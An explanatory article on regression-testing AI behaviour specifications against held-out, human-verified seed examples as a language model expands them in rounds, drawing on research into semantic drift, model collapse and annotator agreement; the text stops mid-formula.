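# Regression testing against held-out seed examples: detecting drift when verified examples are expanded in rounds

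## What is expanded, and why some verified examples are held back

Regression testing against held-out seed examples is a method for checking a specification of AI behaviour, made up of cases and written rules, while a language model expands it. Developers start with a small set of cases that people have judged. They have the model write more cases and rules from some of these and hold back the rest as a fixed test. After each round of expansion, they check whether the specification still leads to the verdicts people gave on the held-back cases. The method tests only the specification, not any AI model later trained on it.

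A verified example consists of a situation, a response and a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) that people have checked. Suppose a project's reviewers have checked 300 examples, all about requests for other people's personal information. In one, a user asks a chatbot for a former colleague's home address, and the chatbot declines but offers to help write a letter that the old employer could forward. The reviewers judge this acceptable. In another, the chatbot responds to the same request by giving the address, which they judge unacceptable. The examples a project collects before any expansion are called its seeds.

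Three hundred seeds cannot cover everything users will ask. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes each action of an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) by eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Emailing a project file to an authorised manager may be fine, while emailing the same file to an outsider may break the organisation's policy. With just three possible values per field, there would be 6,561 (3⁸) combinations, and 300 examples would cover fewer than 5% of them. Many combinations don't need their own examples, because a single rule can settle thousands at a time, but somebody has to find out which fields a verdict depends on.

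People are also slow at thinking up awkward cases. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, asked 16 people from university mailing lists to write moderation instructions for a student forum and a restaurant review site. They had up to ten minutes for each and started with the same three test cases. Working by hand, participants ended with 7.9 cases on average, and 27% of the cases they tried exposed a mistake by the model. When a language model proposed cases for them to label, they ended with 14.2 on average, and 52% of the cases they tried exposed a mistake.

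### One expansion round

An expansion round has four steps. Developers sample a few examples from the current set and put them in a prompt. The model generates new situations with responses and verdicts, or a written rule that accounts for the verdicts in the prompt. A filter removes output that is malformed, repetitive or detectably wrong. The rest is added to the set, which the next round samples from, so a mistake added in round 2 can become an example in a round 3 prompt. The examples and rules added up to a given round form the expanded specification. Round 0 is the specification before any expansion.

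The historical pattern comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). To generate training data for the language model GPT-3, the researchers started a pool with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At every step they drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted GPT-3 to write more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it chose the answer first and then wrote a matching input, because otherwise the inputs leaned towards one label. For example, when the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, was below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool. Other filters dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, answers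 that repeated the input, and instances that paired the same input with different answers. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions.

None of these filters checks whether an answer is right. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the instances were valid in every field. GPT-3 is weak by present standards, so the 54% can't be assumed to hold for current models. The figure also doesn't measure how errors build up over rounds, because Wang and colleagues always used original seeds as the examples when generating inputs and answers. The pattern of errors is still instructive, because GPT-3 was good at inventing plausible tasks but much worse at answering them correctly, and a filter for novelty doesn't remove wrong answers. Newer pipelines often use a language model as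 the filter, which can catch wrong answers, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* that this introduces biases specific to the filtering model.

Lee and Kahng built a system that applies a similar loop to rules of behaviour, with a person deciding what is right. In their example, a bank's chatbot should answer only financial questions. A model generates a borderline input, a question about managing one's credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses it as a question about employment. The developer marks the refusal as incorrect and writes down why. The model then generates three similar inputs, which the developer also labels, to test whether the stated reason holds beyond the first case. Next, the model drafts a new instruction telling the chatbot to always answer credit-score questions, even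 when they relate to work or housing. The developer can edit or reject the draft. After each revision, the system reruns the instructions on every case collected so far. In a simulation of eight such rounds, which used fixed if-then rules in place of the developer, accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.588, and more than half of the gain came in the first round.

### Broadening and drift

A round can change the situations that a specification covers, the verdicts it leads to, and the wording of its rules, each separately from the others. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which generates variants of mathematics problems, uses a simple example: if Alice has five apples and gives two to Bob, how many remain? New names and numbers leave the calculation the same, but if Alice then buys more apples, the calculation changes too. *VeRA* can keep these two kinds of variation apart because a program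 computes every answer, whereas no program computes whether a chatbot may hand out an address. If the former colleague in the invented project becomes a former tenant whose deposit the user wants to return, it is not obvious whether the verdict should stay the same.

A rule's wording is a poor guide to its verdicts, because rules that look different can agree on every case and a small omission can reverse a verdict. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult cases for tool-using agents, reports such an omission. A baggage policy gave passengers a free allowance and let them buy additional bags for $50 each. A language model extracted from this policy a rule that baggage must not exceed the free allowance. The rule sounds plausible, but an agent that followed it would turn away a customer willing to pay for an extra bag.

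That is drift, an unintended change in what the specification requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a method for broadening a specification deliberately. An expert picks a dimension that may matter, such as the user's age in a case about protections on an internet service. A model rewrites the case with users of different ages, and people say what the rule should be for each. The specification then covers ages it did not cover before.

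Drift can easily occur where seeds leave a question open, because a model can fill the gap with whatever is usual elsewhere. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a one-sentence definition instead of verified examples, and had a model use web searches to expand it into sections of an advertising policy. For exploitative advertisements, the model's section worked almost as well as the experts', with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms) of 0.908 against 0.920. For financial claims, it scored 0.597 against the experts' 0.833. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to company-specific compliance language that is hard to recover from the open web.

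Measuring the text alone cannot distinguish broadening from drift, because the difference depends on what people wanted. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with formal rules, addresses this with a check that shows which decisions a drafted rule would change, so that a person can decide whether to adopt the rule. A verified example records such a decision in advance. If the specification used to lead to the reviewers' verdict and now leads to the opposite one, either the specification has drifted or the reviewers have changed their minds, and the reviewers can say which.

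### Regression tests and the fixed starting point

Software developers' standard guard against unintended changes is to keep the tests a program has passed and rerun them after every modification, including the tests for parts nobody meant to touch. If a test that used to pass now fails, the program has regressed. Teams that build on language models have adopted this practice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes sets of 50 to 200 cases with known good outputs, which a team keeps under version control and reruns at every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite that checks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, rather than for identical text.

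A single test failure means less for a language model than for ordinary software. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on choosing which regression tests to run, cites a case study by Ma and colleagues, who point to the models' randomness, their sensitivity to phrasing and differing notions of correctness. They conclude that developers should track groups of related cases, because individual cases are too fine a measure and one overall score is too coarse.

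The test cases for a growing specification have to come from outside the expansion. Suppose the invented project generated from all 300 seeds and then tested on the same 300. The specification would still contain every seed and its verdict, so a judge (a model that applies the specification to a case and returns a verdict) could copy the answers. The test would pass even if the rules around the seeds had gone badly wrong. A milder version of the problem arises with a prompt in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) for having a model repair a faulty principle. The prompt includes comparisons that were already judged correctly under the principle, with an instruction to preserve those judgements. This is sensible, but the same comparisons cannot then show how the revised principle performs on cases that the model did not receive. For their final evaluation, Lee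 and Kahng used 20 real posts per site that were separate from the growing test set.

The invented project therefore splits its 300 seeds. It generates new examples from 100 and uses the other 200, its anchors, only to test the rounds. The anchors include 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable examples, so the test can detect a specification that has become either too strict or too lax. It holds back this many because with fewer anchors, the test could detect only larger losses. Anchors only cover situations similar to those people have already judged, so all 200 can miss drift in the new kinds of situations that the expansion introduces.

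Developers also have to choose what to compare each round with. Nguyen and colleagues use the previous version, and count an update as regressing on a case if the old policy decided it correctly and the new one does not. Their system adds the cases that the old policy got wrong to a list of failures for the next update to repair. This helps, but a series of losses, each small enough to tolerate, can still pass this kind of comparison. Drug-trial researchers call the result bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine trials, explains that drug B may pass as no worse than drug A, and drug C as no worse than B, while the small losses between them go unnoticed.

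Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They tracked the share of sick patients that the software flags and the share of healthy patients that it clears. Each new version lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points against the last approved version if the other measure improved, so each update could pass. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so after eight updates the software was five points worse on each. Under this rule, the simulated software regularly ended up significantly worse than the original on both measures.

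Comparing only with the first version does not protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The rule allowed the gains to be lost because any version about as good as the original still passed. Feng and colleagues had better results with rules that compare each candidate with every previously approved version. For an expanding specification, a comparison with round 0 limits the total loss, and a second comparison with the previous round shows when a loss occurred and protects corrections made in later rounds.

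Small losses compound quickly. If each round keeps 97% of what was right before it and repairs nothing, 86% is left after five rounds (0.97⁵) and 74% after ten (0.97¹⁰). All ten rounds would pass a rule that allows a loss of five percentage points from the previous round. If the loss were measured from round 0 instead, the second round would fail, with 94.1% left. The 97% is assumed for illustration, and real rounds also repair some errors. Accuracy rose in Lee and Kahng's simulation, but every round there added new, correct labels. Experiments are needed to show whether a loop that runs mostly on its own output loses accuracy in this way.

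## How errors build up from one round to the next

Computational linguists ran such experiments long before language models could write examples. They wanted long lists of words in a category, such as diseases or antibodies, without paying people to compile them. Their programs started with a few seed words, looked for phrases those words tended to occur in, and added other words found in the same phrases. The programs then used the longer list to find more phrases, and those phrases to find more words.

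As these lists grow, their subject tends to change, which linguists call semantic drift. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, give the example of a list of women's first names that turns into a list of flowers. The drift starts when the program correctly adds the names Iris and Rose. These words also occur in phrases about gardening, which can lead the program to add tulips and daffodils. Once the list has enough flowers, the program searches mainly for phrases about flowers.

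### Word lists grown from seeds

To measure the drift, McIntosh and Curran had a program collect words for ten biomedical categories from the abstracts of about 16 million medical papers. For each category, they picked five seeds that were as unambiguous as possible. The program then added five words per category in each of 200 iterations, and two experts judged whether the words belonged. On average, 90.3% of the first 200 words belonged, but only 62.0% of words 801 to 1,000 did. In that later range, the figure was 41.5% for antibodies and 33.0% for mutations.

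This happened despite several precautions. The program set aside any word that matched two categories in the same iteration. Four extra categories, including animals and amino acids, captured words that often cause drift. The program also kept using its early, precise phrases after it found new ones.

McIntosh and Curran then added a filter that compares each candidate word with the oldest and newest parts of the list:

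drift ratio = average similarity to the first *n* words ÷ average similarity to the last *m* words

Two words are similar here if they occur in similar contexts. Suppose the list of names has begun to fill with flowers and the next candidate is "tulip". If its average similarity is 0.03 to the early names and 0.30 to the latest additions (invented numbers), its drift ratio is 0.03/0.30, or 0.1. The filter rejected candidates with a ratio below 0.2, which are more than five times as similar to the latest words as to the earliest. McIntosh and Curran found this threshold by trial. A higher threshold made the lists much shorter, and a lower one helped little.

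They used the filter in two ways: inside the loop, where it rejected words before they joined the list, and on the finished list. The table gives the percentage of correct words with *n* = 100 and *m* = 5.

| Words, in order of addition | No filter | Filter afterwards | Filter inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| 401–600 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 801–1,000 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 79.3 |
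| All 1,000 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 82.8 |

Filtering afterwards removed many wrong words, but only after they had brought in others. When the filter deleted one, another wrong word from further down often took its place in the first 1,000. Filtering inside the loop stopped rejected words from leading to new phrases and, through them, to more words. The late figure rose to 87.5% for antibodies and 92.0% for mutations. For a growing specification, this is a reason to test each round before the next one samples from it. A single cleanup at the end can remove a bad example but leave the rules that a model derived from it.

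McIntosh and Curran found every value of *n* below 20 inadequate, including *n* = 5, where the filter compared candidates only with the original seeds. They don't explain why in detail, but a likely reason is that many legitimate words have little in common with any particular five. Raising *n* from 20 to 100 lifted late precision (the share of correct words) from 72.1% to 79.3%, even though most of those first 100 words were unverified and about 12% were wrong. A broad, slightly impure reference set worked better than a tiny, clean one. The invented project's 200 anchors are both broader and cleaner, but if only five of them concern, say, medical records, a comparison within that topic has the same weakness.

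Results also depended heavily on the seeds. When McIntosh and Curran reran the program with ten random sets of correct words as seeds, precision over the first 100 words ranged from 79.3% to 93.5%. At words 401 to 600, the random sets averaged 66.8% without the filter and 73.1% with it, while the hand-picked seeds gave about 82% with or without it. A single expansion is thus weak evidence about a method, because a different 100 of the project's 300 seeds might have drifted more or less. To take advantage of this variation, McIntosh and Curran ran the loop 50 times from different samples of its own early output and combined the lists by vote, which raised precision late in the list from 62.0% to 72.1%.

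### Correct entries that lead to wrong ones

Li, He and colleagues, in *Diagnosing and Minimizing Semantic Drift in Iterative Bootstrapping Extraction*, traced errors to the entries that caused them. Their program processed 326 million sentences to learn which things belong to which categories. From a sentence about "animals such as dog, cat, pig and chicken", it learned that a chicken is an animal. Later it processed a sentence about common food from animals, "such as pork, beef, and chicken". Because it had already recorded chicken as an animal, it treated the whole list as animals and added pork and beef.

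Precision fell from over 90% in the first iteration to under 50% after five. At first, drift caused no more than 30% of the errors, and the rest had causes such as typos and incomplete sentences. After several iterations, drift caused over 80%. Li and colleagues found that a small number of early entries, which they call drifting points, had led to most of the drift. Some of these entries were wrong, such as New York in a list of countries, but others, such as chicken, were correct.

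A reviewer who checks entries one at a time will approve chicken. The same could happen with verdicts. Suppose the invented project's reviewers accept a response that gives a plumber's phone number from the plumber's own website. A model could turn this into a rule that chatbots may share any publicly available contact details, and the next round could approve giving out a private person's home address from an old directory. The original example is still correct, so the fault shows up only when somebody applies the new rule to a case like the former colleague's address.

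Li and colleagues trained a classifier to find drifting points and then removed the errors that followed from them. They could do this because the program's records showed which entries had led to which. In 20 categories they had labelled by hand, the method raised the share of correct entries from 43% to 89%, but also removed 6% of the correct ones. A simple check for entries that appeared in two incompatible categories caught only 16% of the errors.

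### Five years of NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a similar loop on a larger scale. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run that started with 123 categories and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 seeds for each. NELL had four components that extracted facts in different ways. It accepted a fact if one component assigned it very high confidence or if several components extracted it, and it never removed a fact it had accepted. In 67 days it completed 66 iterations and accepted 242,453 facts.

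Judges checked 100 random facts from each third of NELL's run. They found 90% correct in iterations 1 to 22, 71% in iterations 23 to 44 and 57% in iterations 45 to 66. Samples of 100 leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, much smaller than the 33-point fall. The overall figure of 74% overstates NELL's accuracy by the end of the run because it includes the more accurate early facts.

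Part of the decline came from harder facts rather than drift. Carlson and colleagues point out that NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones would have been less accurate even if earlier mistakes had done no harm. Developers who judge an expansion by checking samples of each round's new examples face the same problem, because later rounds may cover harder cases. Anchors avoid this because they are the same cases every time.

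One of NELL's errors shows how a mistake can get past a check that relies on agreement. NELL had correctly listed cookies as a baked good. One component, which looked for phrases, then learned from web pages about browser settings that baked goods "are enabled in" something, and it proposed "persistent cookies" as another baked good. A second component, which looked only at the form of words, also gave this a high score because the phrase ended in "cookies", so NELL accepted it. The two components used different evidence, but both had learned from the same entry. Two language models that check each new example may likewise agree because they share examples in their prompts or learned from similar data.

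The decline also varied widely by topic. For scientists, the judges found 96% of a sample of 25 correct in the first period and 100% in the other two. For card games, where spam from online casinos caused errors, the figures were 40%, 20% and 0%. Precision on which team won which trophy fell from 88% to 72% and then 44%. An average over all anchors could hide a drop like the one for card games, particularly if few anchors cover the topic.

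NELL kept running, with people now correcting it. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that by November 2014 NELL had completed 886 iterations and received 85,088 error reports. Mitchell and colleagues tested the ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations, and 85% were right. That figure can't be compared directly with the 57% from 2010, which came from a random sample of everything NELL had accepted. In the later test, accuracy was fairly high at iteration 166, lower for several hundred iterations, and highest near the end. Mitchell and colleagues think the early peak came from a burst of corrections between iterations 100 and 166, when NELL received 31% of all its feedback. If so, the benefit of the corrections faded when there were fewer of them.

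Some errors survived anyway. NELL came to treat phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team, and it had no easy way to detect that most of them are not. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this that a program that learns on its own can at best detect whether its conclusions are consistent, which doesn't establish that they are correct. Similarly, a specification's examples and rules can be fully consistent with each other and still contradict what the reviewers decided.

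### Repeated rewriting by language models

Language models lose information when they work repeatedly from their own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and news, and a stronger model checked how many of the original facts survived. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the fine had become $50,000 in compensation paid to the bus, and the number 50,000 remained to the end of the chain.

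The damage depended on the task and the settings. For news stories translated by the model Llama 3.1 8B, the factuality score fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When several models translated through several languages in each round, the score had already fallen below 0.08 (out of 1) by the tenth round. Tighter instructions in the prompt reduced the loss, as did a very low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a very low temperature, French translations lost a little in the first two rounds and then stabilised, whereas at a temperature of 1.0 they kept getting worse. Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news stories in English with instructions to keep the full meaning, and facts still disappeared, though more steadily. Their models had only seven to nine billion parameters and are weak by current standards, so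 the rates probably overstate what a current model would lose.

The changes can follow a pattern. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that chains with different starting texts often move towards similar end points, which they call attractors. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and three tasks: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each combination of model, text and task, they ran five chains of 50 steps and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

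To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on *I* ÷ (1 − *s*), and the strength of the pull is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 60 words and *s* is 0.4, a 200-word text ends the first chain at 140 words and a 50-word text ends it at 80. With further chains, each starting from the previous result, both texts approach 100 words.

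Perez and colleagues found that attractors were weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. Writing new examples from old ones is closer to taking inspiration than to rephrasing, so the attractors may be fairly strong in an expansion. If a model tends to refuse, for example, examples on both sides of a boundary could become more cautious each round. The acceptable anchors would then start to fail while the unacceptable ones kept passing.

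A test of one step can miss how errors build up over later steps. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's output was much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who compared two generators on a single round could pick the one that does worse over ten rounds.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) measured a loss of variety when language models, mainly the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, changed a small program 300 times in a row. The programs steer an agent around a grid, and every valid change counted, whether or not it improved the program. The researchers reduced each program to a skeleton by replacing specific commands with general ones, so that "turn left" and "move forward" both became "action". In 87% of the 300-change chains, more than 93% of the changes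 produced a skeleton that had already appeared. Each of those chains therefore had at most about 20 new skeletons, and most of the other changes were substitutions within old ones. An older method, which replaces random parts of a program with random code, did not converge in a comparable way.

In an expansion, the equivalent would be hundreds of requests that all raise the same question, whether a colleague, a neighbour or a cousin is asking for an address, a phone number or an email. Every verdict could be correct and the anchors would keep passing, but the specification would look much broader than it was. A filter on overlapping words, like the one in *Self-Instruct*, might let many of these requests through.

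In all three studies, each step started from only the latest version. A model that receives several examples from a pool, some of them original seeds, is more constrained. The experiments therefore show the direction in which models drift when they have only the latest version to work from, but the rates should not be applied directly to an expansion.

### Where a filter leads in the long run

A filter can turn decline into improvement, at least for a while. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a loop in which a model generates data, a filter accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains only on what the filter accepted. They work out the mathematics for linear regression, where the true relationship is

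*y* = *x* · *θ\** + noise

Here *x* is a list of inputs, *y* is the output, and *θ\** is the list of true weights the model has to estimate. The filter has its own weights, *θc*, and accepts a data point if *y* is close enough to *x* · *θc*. The radius *r* sets how strict the filter is. The filter's bias, Δ, is the distance between *θc* and *θ\**.

In a single round, filtering removes data points that are far off, which makes the next estimate less noisy, but it also shifts the estimate towards *θc*. If the bias is small and enough data are accepted, the reduction in noise outweighs the shift and the model improves.

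Over many rounds, the shift determines where the estimate ends up. Yi and colleagues prove that, leaving sampling noise aside, the expected squared distance between the estimate and *θc* after *k* rounds is at most *ρ*²ᵏ times its starting value, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise disappears too and the estimate converges on *θc*. The true weights don't appear in this result, and a stricter filter only makes the estimate converge faster.

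An invented example with a single weight shows how a biased filter can seem to work at first. The true value is 0, the filter's value is 1, the first estimate is −3, and the distance to the filter's value halves each round. The estimates are then −3, −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. Anyone who stopped checking after round 2 would conclude that the loop worked perfectly. The estimate would have converged on the true value if the filter had been unbiased, and a badly biased filter could have left the model worse than it started.

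Yi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation of 60 rounds, then tried two more realistic tasks. In one, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the most realistic 10% of its own output, as scored by a second model. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. In the other task, they retrained a small language model for 15 rounds on the best 12.5% of its own news summaries. It improved and then levelled off, while a version retrained without the filter stayed near its initial score.

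In both tasks, the filter had information that the generator lacked. The best image filter had trained on all 60,000 real digits, and filters trained on fewer gave smaller gains or led to decline. The summary filter compared each summary with one written by a person. Neither experiment shows that a model can improve by filtering its own output without outside information, which is closer to what happens when the same language model writes and approves new examples.

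The theorem does not apply to a growing specification. An expansion usually changes only the examples in the generating model's prompt, not its weights, and it keeps the seeds, whereas Yi and colleagues' loop discards earlier data. They also note that for language there may be no single true model to converge on. But the reason for the convergence is still relevant, because one filter with a consistent bias makes every selection. Suppose the filter in the invented project treats anything in a public directory as fair to share. In every round, it will reject correct examples that contradict this rule and admit incorrect ones that follow it. The new examples will become more consistent with one another, and the filter will flag fewer problems. The reviewers' verdicts on the anchors can reveal the bias, provided that some anchors involve directories and the judge doesn't have the same bias.

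### Keeping the original data in the pool

How much error builds up depends heavily on whether a loop keeps its original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each trained model generated as many stories as there were in the original set, and the next model trained either on those new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. Error on test stories rose from model to model when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

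Accumulating data also gave the models more to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with equally large sets of purely generated stories. The control models still got worse, only more slowly, which suggests that size alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation. Results were similar for a model of molecular structures. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. In a specification, the equivalent would be losing rare exceptions while keeping the main rule.

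Much of the difference comes from how noise adds up. In the linear case, each generation of data adds random noise. If new data replace old, the noise from every round carries over in full and adds up to 100 units after 100 rounds. If data accumulate, the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pool, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow. In the control, where the data grow but are all newly generated, the contributions shrink only to 1/*i*. Their sum reaches about 5.2 after 100 rounds and grows without limit.

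This is encouraging for an expansion that adds to a pool and never deletes the seeds. But the proof is about random noise, which averages out, and errors don't average out if the model makes the same mistake in every round. McIntosh and Curran's lists and NELL both drifted even though they kept their seeds and every later addition.

Seeds also make up a smaller share of the pool as it grows. If a pool starts with 100 seeds and reaches 2,000 examples, one in 20 is a seed, and about two-thirds of prompts with eight randomly chosen examples will contain no seeds (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). A fixed quota of seeds in every prompt, like the one in *Self-Instruct*, prevents such prompts, but a model can still draw the wrong rule from a correct example.

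## Choosing the held-out examples and keeping them apart

Anchors can reveal a wrong rule only if their verdicts are correct and they have never been used in the expansion. To meet both conditions, developers do four things before round 1. They have more than one person judge each seed, sort the seeds by type of situation and verdict, split each group between generation and testing, and store the anchors where the generation process can't access them.

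### Checking the verdicts

Reviewers agree more readily on some questions than on others. For *CompOrca* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 150 responses according to whether they complied with the user's request, and agreed with the first on 96.7%. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) asked a harder question, which was whether an AI agent followed an airline's or shop's written policy when dealing with a customer. Im and a colleague judged 120 conversations separately and agreed on only 65%. They then met and decided to count an agent as compliant if the final outcome complied, even if the agent had corrected a mistake along the way. When they judged the conversations again, agreement rose to 74%. Judging personal information is more like Im's task, because reviewers have to apply a policy to the details of a case.

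Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who both approve most cases will often match without sharing a standard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Im's annotators scored 0.31 even after their meeting, because they had marked so many conversations as compliant that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. *SpecEval* (2025), which measures how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports low kappas for the same reason. Two reviewers who agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of about 0.8 if half of the cases are acceptable, as among the invented project's anchors, but only 0.44 if both reviewers approve 90% of the cases.

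Reviewers should keep a record of their disagreements after settling them. Im's annotators disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 conversations. They settled each disagreement in a meeting and wrote down the reason, but kept the original labels. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise risks, three people labelled each item. Of the 243 items in the final set, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were ties that other reviewers decided. If an anchor fails in round 4, the team can use a record like this to check whether the reviewers originally agreed on it.

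A seed without a settled verdict can't serve as an anchor, because no result on it would be evidence of drift. But a project that discards every seed its reviewers argued about keeps only the easy ones, and drift may well start near the boundary between verdicts. *CompOrca* gives an idea of how much this kind of filtering can raise a score. A model labelled 450 responses five times, and dropping those whose labels changed raised its agreement with people from 83.3% to 92.0% without improving any of the remaining labels.

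A project short of reviewers might want to use a language model as one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test whether a model is suitable. It starts with items that at least three people have labelled, replaces one human label per item with the model's, and checks that disagreement grows by no more than about 10%. About 100 items are often enough. With a standard prompt, models passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Judging compliance with a specification may be especially hard for models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification, and their kappa was 0.42, mostly because they interpreted its principles differently. A model reviewer may also share the generating model's biases, which would then be built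 into the anchors.

### Splitting and sealing

A useful type is a group of situations that one bad rule could affect together, such as requests that involve medical records or public directories. A stratified split divides each combination of type and verdict separately. Suppose 30 of the invented project's 300 seeds involve public directories, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. Two-thirds of the project's seeds become anchors, so 20 of the directory cases do, ten with each verdict, and the other ten are left for generation. A plain random draw gets these proportions right only on average. If a type had six seeds, there would be a 9% chance that all six became anchors, leaving none for generation.

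The project should assign all seeds that share a situation, along with any close variants, either to the generation prompts or to the anchors. If one of the two responses to the request for a former colleague's address went into the generation prompts and the other became an anchor, the anchor would test little more than whether the judge can invert a verdict.

In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), a model rewrites an agent's prompt until the agent passes a set of visible tests, while 30–60% of the tests stay hidden. For each branch of the agent's decision tree, the main test is visible, and paraphrases and variants of it are hidden. This split is a good way to find prompts that work only for particular wordings, but it is a weaker test of how the agent handles unfamiliar situations.

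The mix of anchors doesn't have to match what users ask, as long as nobody reads the total score as accuracy in use. In *CompOrca*, the model's final labels matched people's on 92.0% of the sample but on an estimated 97.2% of the full dataset, because the sample overrepresented non-compliant responses, on which the model did worse. The invented project can report each type separately and, if it needs one overall figure, weight the types by how often they occur.

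Sealing the anchors means that neither the generating model nor the filter can read them, and nobody can change them unnoticed. Rehan's system keeps the hidden tests in storage that the prompt-writing model cannot open, and runs them in a separate environment once the prompt is finished. The same model can write both the tests and the prompt, but only in separate sessions. The invented project can store its 200 anchors the same way and record a checksum of the file (a short code that changes if the file does).

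Rehan's results show why visible tests aren't enough. Prompts that passed every visible test also passed 97% of the hidden ones on average. After Rehan changed the requirements and the model revised the prompts to pass a new set of visible tests, the revised prompts passed only 78% of the hidden ones, and the worst passed 51%.

### How many anchors are enough

Suppose a specification leads to the wrong verdict in a share *p* of the situations that the anchors represent. The chance that *n* independent anchors all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, who are concerned with side effects in small medical trials, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

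upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were above this bound, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one anchor failing. The table shows the results of the exact formula for the invented project.

| Anchors that all pass | Number | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1.5% |
| All with one verdict | 100 | 3.0% |
| Public directories | 20 | 13.9% |
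| Public directories, one verdict | 10 | 25.9% |

The total can therefore be perfect even if one verdict in seven on public directories is wrong. An imperfect total can be just as misleading. If a new rule lets the chatbot share anything in a directory, all ten directory anchors labelled unacceptable may fail while everything else passes, and the total is still 95%. A milder fault may not show up at all. If the specification is wrong about 10% of directory cases, there is a 12% chance that all 20 directory anchors pass (0.9²⁰). Drug-safety specialists likewise apply the 3/*n* rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

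Some anchors will usually fail even in round 0, so developers also need to know how well they can tell a small failure rate from a larger one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of an engineering statistics handbook, gives a formula for testing whether a failure rate has risen from *p₀* to *p₁*:

*n* = ((*a*√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + *b*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*))²

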